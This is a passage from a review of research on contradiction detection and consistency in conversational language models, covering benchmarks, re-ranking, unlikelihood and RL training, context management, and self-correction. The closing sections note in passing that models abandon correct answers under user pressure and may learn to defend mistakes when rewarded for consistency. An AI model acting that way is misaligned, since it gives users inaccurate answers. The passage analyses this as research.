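*Dialogue You Can Trust* (Ebubechukwu, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2024) repeated the 2023 comparison, this time testing GPT-4o on the same conversations with the same prompts. Across seven kinds of error, GPT-4o's accuracy was comparable to people's and significantly better than GPT-3.5's. It had the highest accuracy on commonsense contradictions, ahead of people, and was just behind them on self-contradictions.

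This looks like a reversal in a single year, but the scoring was generous. Where the two human labels differed, the researchers counted the model as correct whichever answer it gave. It could be wrong only by disagreeing with both people. Under this rule, a program that never reported a commonsense contradiction would be wrong only on the 185 replies that both people had flagged:

1 − 185 / 1,634 ≈ 0.89

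That is above the 82% on which the two people agreed, so a model can beat the human figure without detecting anything. For self-contradictions, the silent program would score about 97%. GPT-4o scored 93%, roughly level with people, so it must have flagged a good many replies that neither person objected to. Its lead over GPT-3.5 on commonsense contradictions was not statistically significant, and GPT-3.5 did slightly better on partner contradictions. GPT-4o may well have been better than GPT-3.5 at this task, but the study can't show that it matched people.

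Evidence of progress is clearer for contradictions among stated facts. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) described an imaginary map by giving each place's position relative to the next. The descriptions were impossible. For example, A might be east of B, B east of C, and C east of A, so a detector that compares pairs of statements would find no contradiction. The models had to say where one place lay relative to another or answer that the information was inconsistent.

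| Model | Inconsistency recognized |
|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.95% |
| o1-mini | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.2% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.5% |

The top three are reasoning models, and they seem to lead because they can follow a chain of relations, which a model has to do to detect that a place can't be where the conversation puts it. When the researchers described a consistent map in the same way, GPT-4o got more than 70% of the directions wrong, while o4-mini got none wrong on one axis and 3% on the other.

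The test has weaknesses. The instructions mentioned that the information might be inconsistent, which a user would not normally do. Every description was in fact inconsistent, so a model that always answered "inconsistent" would have scored 100%. There were 380 questions, which is the number of ordered pairs among 20 places, so they may all be about a single map. Above all, the models received every fact they needed, so the only K they had to supply was the rule that directions carry over from one place to the next.

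### Newer models in conversation

The closest test of newer models in conversation covers contradictions by the user. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* introduced UC-Bench, a benchmark built from real chatbot conversations. In the paper's opening example, a user asks for a trip for their wife and children, then requests a dinner with wine pairings and a late-night jazz show. The user hasn't withdrawn the first request, and the two conflict only if one assumes that young children don't belong at a late-night jazz show.

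The researchers tested 16 models on 60 such conversations in two ways. In the first, the models replied to the user, and another model judged whether each reply recognized the conflict. In the second, the models were asked to classify the user's last message as normal, an open revision of an earlier request, or an implicit conflict.

| Model | Recognized while replying | Recognized when asked to classify |
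|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 32% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28% | 40% |
| Average of 16 models | 20% | 25% |

Most models went along with the new request. Asking them directly about conflicts helped on average, but GPT-5.5 did worse, recognizing only 7 of the 60 conflicts when classifying, compared with 18 while replying. It must have had the everyday knowledge needed for the 11 or more that it recognized only while replying, so it probably disagreed with the annotators about which requests count as conflicts. GPT-5.5 identified 11% of the full benchmark's 127 implicit conflicts, and Claude Opus 4.8 identified 43%.

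It is debatable which requests count as contradictory. The parents might hire a babysitter for the evening, and then the requests wouldn't conflict. The results compare only models, so they don't show how many people would have noticed the conflicts. The only hint comes from the training data that the researchers generated in the same three categories. Two reviewers labeled 100 of those examples and agreed with a kappa of 0.91, but automatic checks had already removed doubtful cases.

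GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are no longer the newest models, and no published study seems to compare the latest ones with people at finding contradictions in the same conversations. The closest is HorizonBench, in which people inferred changed preferences far better than GPT-6 Astra did, but they answered a different and smaller set of questions.

*Humanity's First Exam* tests the latest models, but its questions are not part of a conversation. The final version has 136 groups of four similar questions. Kelly and colleagues tested each model six times per question, and the five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, compared with 90.8% for one person. The models did better even though the researchers had kept only questions that at least one model got wrong during development.

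Models did less well when they had to be right every time. If a model answers a question correctly in c of its six tries, the chance that four tries picked at random from the six are all correct is:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A model that is right five times out of six has a single-try accuracy of 83%, but this chance is only 5/15, or one third. Kelly and colleagues multiply the chances for the four questions in a group, so a single mistake in 24 answers lowers the score for the group from 1 to one third. By this measure, the five best models averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 92%, and Gemini 4 Carbon fell from 96% on single tries to 81%.

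There is no human score to compare with these, because each person answered each question only once and never saw the variants. The measure still matters for conversations, because a user who relies on an assistant for a long time needs it to apply the same everyday fact every time.

Most of the remaining errors, about 73%, came from misreading an image and had little to do with common sense. The best models were reliable on 89% of the question groups on reasoning and language (about 16 of 18), which include everyday physics and implied meaning. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had answered a familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. Commonsense contradictions arise in a similar way. When someone mentions a trip, a model may give the usual reply, wishing them a good one, and overlook the detail that makes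 that reply wrong.

### Possible reasons for the gap

One explanation is that models have the everyday knowledge but don't apply it unless something in the text prompts them to. Shi, You and colleagues (2024) tested both abilities in *CORECODE*, using Chinese conversations of about 19 turns. Annotators took a phrase from each conversation and wrote two replacements that made no sense there. When the phrase was removed and ChatGPT had to choose among the original and the two replacements, it was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. When it had to find a nonsensical phrase already in the conversation, its F1 score was 0.104 out of 1.

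The contrast suggests that a model can recognize the sensible option when given choices and still fail to notice a senseless phrase on its own. But part of the contrast comes from the scoring. In the second task, F1 measured how many words the answer shared with the annotated phrase, so a model lost points if it quoted too much or added an explanation. The annotators' supervisors didn't always agree, with a kappa of 0.81 between the two lead reviewers and 0.59 among the six quality inspectors.

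UC-Bench supports the same explanation. Its annotators recorded why each implicit conflict was a conflict. Models usually called the message normal when their explanations missed that reason, and were right more often when their explanations included it. This is only a correlation, but the HorizonBench experiment also supports this account, because models did better once the user stated the new preference outright. Of the explanations considered here, this one has the best evidence.

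People may also notice these errors because they have lived through similar situations. Finch and colleagues imply this with the word "inexperience", but they only sorted mistakes by how they looked and didn't test whether experience would have prevented them. Some results from Lin and colleagues count against the idea. They gave models ten facts about a family of eleven people, such as who was whose father, and asked how other pairs were related. The models had to supply the rules themselves, for instance that a father's father is a grandfather. Llama 3 8B got 69% of the relations wrong, but GPT-4o got only 14% wrong and o4-mini 2%, even though none of these models has ever had a family. Experience may matter more for situations that people rarely describe in writing, but no study cited here has compared those with situations that people often describe.

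People may also be better at keeping track of who knows what. The objection to the chatbot's praise for *Planet Her* depends on what the chatbot could have heard by then. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, studied this in six recorded conversations with 1,142 utterances. In each, one person searched a building while another guided the search by voice from an incomplete map. Using the transcripts, three models and a pair of people recorded what both speakers believed, wanted and had agreed to do after each utterance. A second pair of people made a reference version with the help of video. The models kept coherent records when the language was straightforward, but made systematic errors where the task required spatial reasoning or the transcript contained the hesitations and false starts of ordinary speech.

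Those errors could easily lead to contradictions. If the searcher thinks the green box is in room 3 and the guide thinks it is in room 2, a model that merges the two beliefs will misjudge what either person says next. But some of the differences from the reference version were unavoidable, because the video showed things nobody had said aloud. Six conversations about one task are also limited evidence for a claim about dialogue in general.

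*SocialNLI* (2025) used conversations with sarcasm or irony, where the literal words are a poor guide to what the speaker thinks. People and models wrote arguments for and against inferences about the dialogues, and people checked whether the arguments were accurate. People's arguments were accurate 92.6% of the time, o1's 85.2% and GPT-4o's 80.4%. The comparison covered only 27 inferences from nine dialogues, so the gap between people and o1 is about two inferences. The study also found signs that models were worse at weighing arguments than at producing them, so a model judge may be able to state the case against a reply and still accept it.

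The last explanation is that such errors are rare in the text that models learn from. People seldom wish a good trip to someone who isn't going anywhere, and they write about why that would be odd even less often. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly, for example by counting such errors in training data or varying their number. Rarity also need not be an obstacle, because a model that has learned what people usually say should assign a low probability to an odd reply, which could serve as a warning sign.

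Experiments with extra training provide indirect evidence that models miss these contradictions because they have seen too few examples. UC-Bench trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, on 2,487 artificial examples. The share of implicit conflicts it identified rose from 13% to 84%, about twice that of Claude Opus 4.8. In CORECODE, the F1 for locating senseless phrases also rose with the number of training examples. However, both results could also occur if the training mainly taught the models what a particular group of annotators counts as a contradiction.

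Some of the gains in CORECODE were superficial. When Shi and colleagues relabeled the answer options in their multiple-choice tasks from letters to numbers, the trained models became less accurate. The quality of the training examples also mattered. The UC-Bench researchers normally checked that each artificial conflict rested on two specific requirements that were incompatible. When they checked only the finished conversation, the same small model identified 24% of the conflicts after training.

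## Preventing and repairing contradictions

Developers can try to prevent contradictions by using a detector to choose among a chatbot's candidate replies, training the model against contradictions, or changing the text it reads before it replies. To repair a contradiction after the user objects, they can look for the earlier mistake. Researchers have tried all four approaches, but they measured success in such different ways that their results are hard to compare.

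### Choosing among several replies

Nie and colleagues tried re-ranking on 76 turns in which people had caught BlenderBot, a chatbot from 2020, contradicting itself. They had BlenderBot generate new candidate replies for each turn and used their DECODE detector to choose among them. The candidates came from beam search, which builds the ten most likely replies in parallel, and from top-k sampling, which draws each token at random from the 40 most likely. A reply counted as a contradiction if at least two people judged it to be one.

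| How the reply was chosen | Contradictions, according to people | Contradictions, according to the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 84.2% | 69.7% |
| Beam search, re-ranked | 55.3% | 46.1% |
| Top-k sampling | 69.7% | 42.1% |
| Top-k sampling, re-ranked | 39.5% | 2.6% |

Choosing among ten beam search candidates helped less than one might expect. If each had an independent 69.7% chance of triggering the detector, all ten would do so in about 3% of cases (0.697^10). The detector still flagged the chosen reply in 46% of cases. Nie and colleagues found that the ten candidates were often slight rewordings of one another. In Dana's conversation they might include "Now beat in the two eggs" and "Beat in both eggs", and picking the best of these doesn't help. Sampling gives more varied replies. Drawing 20 replies and keeping the most likely one, without using the detector, also brought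 contradictions down to 55.3%.

In the last row of the table, the detector flagged only 2 of the 76 replies after re-ranking, but people found contradictions in 30. Choosing the reply that a detector scores best also selects for the contradictions it misses, so the detector's score is no longer a fair measure of consistency.

The 76 turns were also unusually hard, since BlenderBot had already failed on them. When the researchers added 100 turns without a contradiction, re-ranking lowered the human-judged contradiction rate from 38.3% to 32.0% with beam search and from 31.8% to 25.6% with top-k sampling. These reductions of about a fifth or less are probably closer to what a user would notice, though even this mixture has far more contradictions than ordinary conversation.

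### Training against contradictions

Re-ranking doesn't change the model, which remains as likely as before to write the contradiction. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, tried to lower that probability directly. Ordinary training gives a model a reply that a person wrote and raises the probability of each of its tokens. Unlikelihood training adds examples of what the model should not write and lowers the probability of theirs. Leaving out an optional weight for individual tokens, the combined loss is:

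loss = −Σ log p(token of a good reply) − α × Σ log(1 − p(token of a contradicting reply))

Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, and α sets how much the bad examples count. Suppose the assistant has said that a recipe contains no egg, and after "now beat in the" the model gives "ricotta" a probability of 70% and "eggs" 20%. The first term is −log 0.70, or 0.36. It would be the same if the 20% belonged to "spinach", because ordinary training doesn't distinguish between harmless alternatives and contradictions. With α at 1, the second term adds −log 0.80, or 0.22, for "eggs". If "eggs" had a probability of 90%, the second term would add 2.30, so the penalty is largest where the model is most likely to contradict itself.

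For contradictions, Li and colleagues took their examples from Dialogue NLI, using the entailing and neutral pairs as good replies. The penalty applies to every token of a contradicting sentence, including harmless words such as "now" and "the", so training on the good replies presumably has to undo some of its effect on those words.

The method clearly reduces surface faults. In conversations between people with assigned personas, it cut repetition within replies by 89% and copying from the earlier text by 69%. The evidence on contradictions is weaker. Nie and colleagues point out that the study reported perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model, but did not count contradictions in the model's replies. A model can learn to assign low probability to listed contradictions and still write others.

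Reinforcement learning avoids the need for a list, because the model writes its own conversations and receives a score for each reply. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* used it on Llama 3.1 8B, which played a patient in therapy, a student, or a partner in casual conversation. A larger Llama model judged whether two texts were consistent, with J = 1 if they were and 0 if not. For a persona P and the character's lines r_1 to r_T, two of the paper's three measures are:

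prompt-to-line = (1/T) × Σ J(P, r_t)

line-to-line = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ min over i < t of J(r_i, r_t), for t from 2 to T

The third measure is the paper's multiple-choice test on the character's backstory.

Suppose a simulated patient whose persona fears crowds says so in line 3, says in line 7 that she loves big parties, and says again in line 9 that she fears crowds. Only line 7 of the ten lines conflicts with the persona, so prompt-to-line consistency is 9/10. Line-to-line consistency is 7/9, because line 7 contradicts line 3 and her return to the persona in line 9 contradicts line 7.

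The researchers used prompt-to-line consistency as the reward. Each reply was scored, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization made high-scoring replies more likely. Training raised this consistency score by 58.5% in casual conversation, 20.6% for the student and 37.6% for the patient. These must be relative gains, because the untrained model already scored 0.62, 0.82 and 0.66 out of 1 in an earlier test. If its starting scores were similar here, the share of out-of-character lines fell from 38% to about 2% in casual conversation and from 34% to about 10% for the patient.

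Those large improvements are in keeping to a persona. The experiment gives less evidence about contradictions between turns, which the reward did not target. In casual conversation the untrained model already scored 0.99 on line-to-line consistency. The same kind of judge supplied both the reward and the reported score, so the model may have learned the judge's preferences along with consistency. People who rated a small number of the new conversations also saw an improvement, but human ratings are not a firm standard either. In the paper's tables, people agreed with each other 73% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.30.

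### A record of the conversation

Training can't restore a detail that the model overlooks or no longer has in its input. D-SMART, the system that Lei and colleagues built, instead gives the model an organised record of what the participants have said. After each exchange, a language model condenses the user's message and the reply into a plain statement, and other software converts the statement into a graph of linked facts, such as "flat, lacks, freezer". The language model then compares the new facts with the old ones and names any that the new ones contradict or replace. The software deletes those and adds the new facts:

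new record = (old record − conflicting facts) + new facts

To answer a message, the model searches the record step by step, building the reasoning tree. At each step it can look up everything linked to an item, look for a path between two items, write down a thought, or answer. It proposes up to three of these actions from each of its most promising lines of reasoning, scores every result from 0 to 1, and continues with the best three. For Dana's dessert, one branch might look up the flat, find that it lacks a freezer, note that ice cream would melt, and suggest a lemon tart. A branch that never looked up the flat might still suggest ice cream, and the method then depends on the model scoring that branch lower.

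The paper's summary claims a gain of more than 48% in consistency. This figure comes from Qwen3-8B. The share of its turns that the conversation history entails, according to a small NLI model, rose from 26.2% to 38.7%, a relative increase of 48%. The average consistency score, which also takes contradictions into account, rose by only 10%, from 0.627 to 0.689.

Neither number is a 48% drop in contradictions. By the score's definition, the average gap between the probabilities of entailment and contradiction is twice the score, minus 1. For Qwen, this gap rose from 0.25 to 0.38, almost exactly as much as the share of entailed turns did. If that share is close to the average probability of entailment, the probability of contradiction was about 1% both before and after. The same rough estimate for GPT-4o gives a drop from about 2% to almost nothing. By this measure, there were few contradictions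 to remove, perhaps because the test conversations averaged only three turns. Most of the gain came from replies that stayed closer to what the participants had already said.

Sticking to the record did not make Qwen's replies worse. GPT-4's ratings of them rose from 7.79 to 8.58 out of 10. Both the record and the reasoning tree mattered for Qwen, the small model. On a harder quarter of the test, it scored 7.80 alone, 5.69 with only the record, and 8.86 with both. GPT-4o did best with the record alone, at 9.17. With GPT-4o, the whole system took 9.8 seconds per reply instead of 3.5, plus about 6 seconds to update the record, which can happen while the user is typing.

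The updating rule handles self-contradictions poorly because it replaces old facts with new ones regardless of who stated them. When the assistant tells Dana to beat in two eggs, the record drops "no egg" and stores the eggs, so the assistant's later replies would be consistent with its mistake.

### Rebuilding the request from the user's messages

Removing all of the assistant's replies from such a record keeps its mistakes out and helps with some tasks, but it also deletes useful work, as the experiments on models' early guesses showed. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) introduces AC3, a method intended to remove the mistakes while keeping the useful work. Before each reply, a separate model reads only the user's messages and writes down what the user wants. It then reads the whole conversation and notes which of the assistant's work fits that description.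 If it finds a serious problem, the software replaces the conversation with the description and the approved work, followed by the user's latest message.

On all 107 database tasks from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, in which users reveal a request piece by piece, GPT-5.4-mini got 56.1% right with the ordinary history, 69.2% when the software removed its earlier replies, and 75.7% with AC3. Using a model only to summarise the history faithfully did not help, as GPT-5.4-mini then got 53.3% right. The summaries did not flag an assistant error in any of 340 cases, so a summary can carry a wrong guess forward as if it were established.

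The first step, in which the analysing model compiles the user's request, had to exclude the assistant's replies. When the model could read them, accuracy on a set of hard maths problems fell from 80% to 40%, below the 60% that the assistant reached without help. Telling the model to rely only on what the user had stated did not close the gap. These results come from single runs on small sets, but the effect was similar in programming and database tasks. This suggests that a model checking a conversation for mistakes can adopt them.

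AC3 is much less useful when the assistant's turns contain information that exists nowhere else. In a simulated help desk for a telephone company, where agents look things up with tools, removing the assistant's turns lowered success to 0% for all three models tested. The best version of AC3 reached 58% to 72%, but leaving the history unchanged did better, at 68% to 79%. On real chats, GPT-5-mini as judge preferred AC3's replies to those written without the assistant's earlier turns, but three other judges in a separate check preferred the replies written without those turns.

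The method also discards more than it needs to. In one test it kept only 5 of 66 passages from the assistant's earlier replies, and none of those that had helped the model answer correctly. For Dana, the rebuilt request would include her diet and her lack of a freezer, which should prevent the ham and perhaps the ice cream. But only the assistant said that the lasagne was free of egg, so if the summary of approved work omits that, the assistant could easily contradict it. The researchers measured completed tasks and judges' preferences, not contradictions, so they would not have noticed this kind of error.

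### Finding the turn that went wrong

Sometimes nobody detects a problem until the user rejects a suggestion. Rewriting the conversation, as Wen and colleagues did, can correct a stored dialogue but can't change what the user has already read, so the assistant has to work out which earlier turn it misunderstood. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) treats this as a problem of probability. Its method, Loci, considers everything the user might want and identifies which of the assistant's interpretations would have to be wrong in each case.

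Their example is a user who asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m.", which the assistant records as before 6 p.m. Suppose it has also recorded, correctly, that the user wants a direct flight for under $200. It proposes a cheap direct morning flight, and the user says no. Four other flights remain. Assume that each interpretation is right with a probability of 0.9 and that all misreadings are equally likely. Each flight then gets a factor of 0.9 for every recorded requirement it meets and 0.1 for every one it breaks:

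| Flight | Requirements it breaks | Weight | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening, direct, $150 | Time | 0.081 | 32% |
| Evening, direct, $180 | Time | 0.081 | 32% |
| Evening, one stop, $120 | Time, direct | 0.009 | 4% |
| Morning, direct, $400 | Price | 0.081 | 32% |

The probability that an interpretation is wrong is the combined share of the flights that contradict it, which is 68% for the time, 32% for the price and 4% for the direct flight. These add up to more than 100% because the flight with one stop contradicts two interpretations, so its share is counted twice.

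The assistant then decides what to do about the requirement most likely to be wrong. If the probability of a mistake is low, the assistant keeps every requirement and continues. If the probability is in the middle, the assistant asks the user to confirm the requirement, and if the probability is high, the assistant deletes the requirement. Deleting a valid requirement means asking for it again, and keeping a wrong one leads to more wrong suggestions, so the researchers chose the two probability thresholds by testing different values on other examples.

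Morosini and colleagues tested the method mainly on guessing games like Twenty Questions. In games where Llama 3.1 8B wrote the questions and interpreted the answers, recovering from a wrong guess took an average of 8.1 further interactions with the method, compared with 20.2 when checking the most recent interpretations first and 41.8 when starting again. The method needed 46% to 79% fewer interactions than the best alternative for each subject. Asking Llama to find its own misinterpretation worked less well than the method, which fits the AC3 finding that a model's mistakes also affect its attempts to diagnose them.

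The saving was smaller for hotel and restaurant bookings, where the method took 2.6 interactions and starting again took 3.2. In that test, the researchers had inserted the errors, and the simulated users always answered a check correctly. The method also needs a complete list of the things a user might want, which exists for flights but not for most conversations. It repairs only the assistant's understanding of the user, and does not check whether the assistant's own claims about a recipe agree with each other.

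### When the earlier statement should change

Each of these methods aims to keep the model consistent with some part of the conversation, but that part can be wrong. A model rewarded for consistency could learn to defend a mistake, such as the claim that tomatoes are native to Italy.

A less accurate assistant can get a higher consistency score. Suppose two assistants each answer 100 questions, get 20 wrong, and are later asked all 100 again. One repeats every answer, so it is 100% consistent and 80% correct. The other openly corrects 15 of its false answers and repeats the rest, so it is 95% correct the second time, but only 85% consistent if the score counts every conflict with an earlier statement.

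Re-ranking with DECODE would probably place a correction such as "I was wrong, tomatoes come from the Americas" below another claim that they come from Italy, because withdrawn claims still count. Unlikelihood training on contradicting pairs takes no account of which sentence is true. Line-to-line consistency penalises a return to the persona after a lapse, and would also penalise a correction. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that its approach may punish justified changes of mind, particularly in therapy. A realistic simulated patient would not cheer up after one kind sentence, but should be able to improve.

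The same objection applies when the user changes their mind. AC3 and D-SMART handle this fairly well because both are designed to update their record of what the user has asked for. Loci can't, because it is built on the assumption that the user wants the same thing throughout. If Dana rejects a vegetable dish because she has started to eat fish, Loci will search for a misunderstanding that didn't occur.

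Not counting announced corrections as contradictions answers part of the objection. For a fictional character there is often no truth outside the persona, so consistency is a reasonable target. But models also abandon correct answers under pressure from the user, so a good measure has to reward changes that correct an error and penalise those that introduce one.

None of the methods above comes with such a measure. The closest is in the benchmark Lei and colleagues used, which has one task where the assistant should accept a valid correction and another where it should keep a correct answer that the user disputes. But a proper correction contradicts the conversation history, so it would tend to lower their consistency score. GPT-4's rating of the response could still be high, but the main results combine these two tasks with eleven others.

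The harm from rewarding consistency depends on how readily models already correct their own mistakes. Yang and Jia (2025) studied this in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, using three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They asked for things like a politician born in New York City and collected wrong answers that the model could recognise as wrong when questioned separately. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton but give a different birthplace when asked where she was born. They then let the model continue writing after its wrong answer. The best of the three took back 26% of its wrong answers on one set of questions, and the worst took back 1.5% on another.

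The models' internal states suggest why. A probe trained on other questions to separate true answers from false ones was better at predicting whether a model would withdraw an answer than whether the answer was right. So the models seem to have treated many of their wrong answers as true when they gave them. When the researchers shifted the internal state towards "false", the models withdrew more than 70% of all answers, including correct ones, and when they shifted it towards "true", the models withdrew almost none.

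Further training on examples of withdrawing wrong answers and keeping right ones improved the models' behaviour, mainly by making that internal signal more accurate. This suggests that developers can train a model to correct itself selectively. Yang and Jia studied only immediate corrections within the same reply, and they left out reasoning models, which often change course while working through an answer. It is unclear whether similar training would help an assistant correct a claim it made ten turns earlier.
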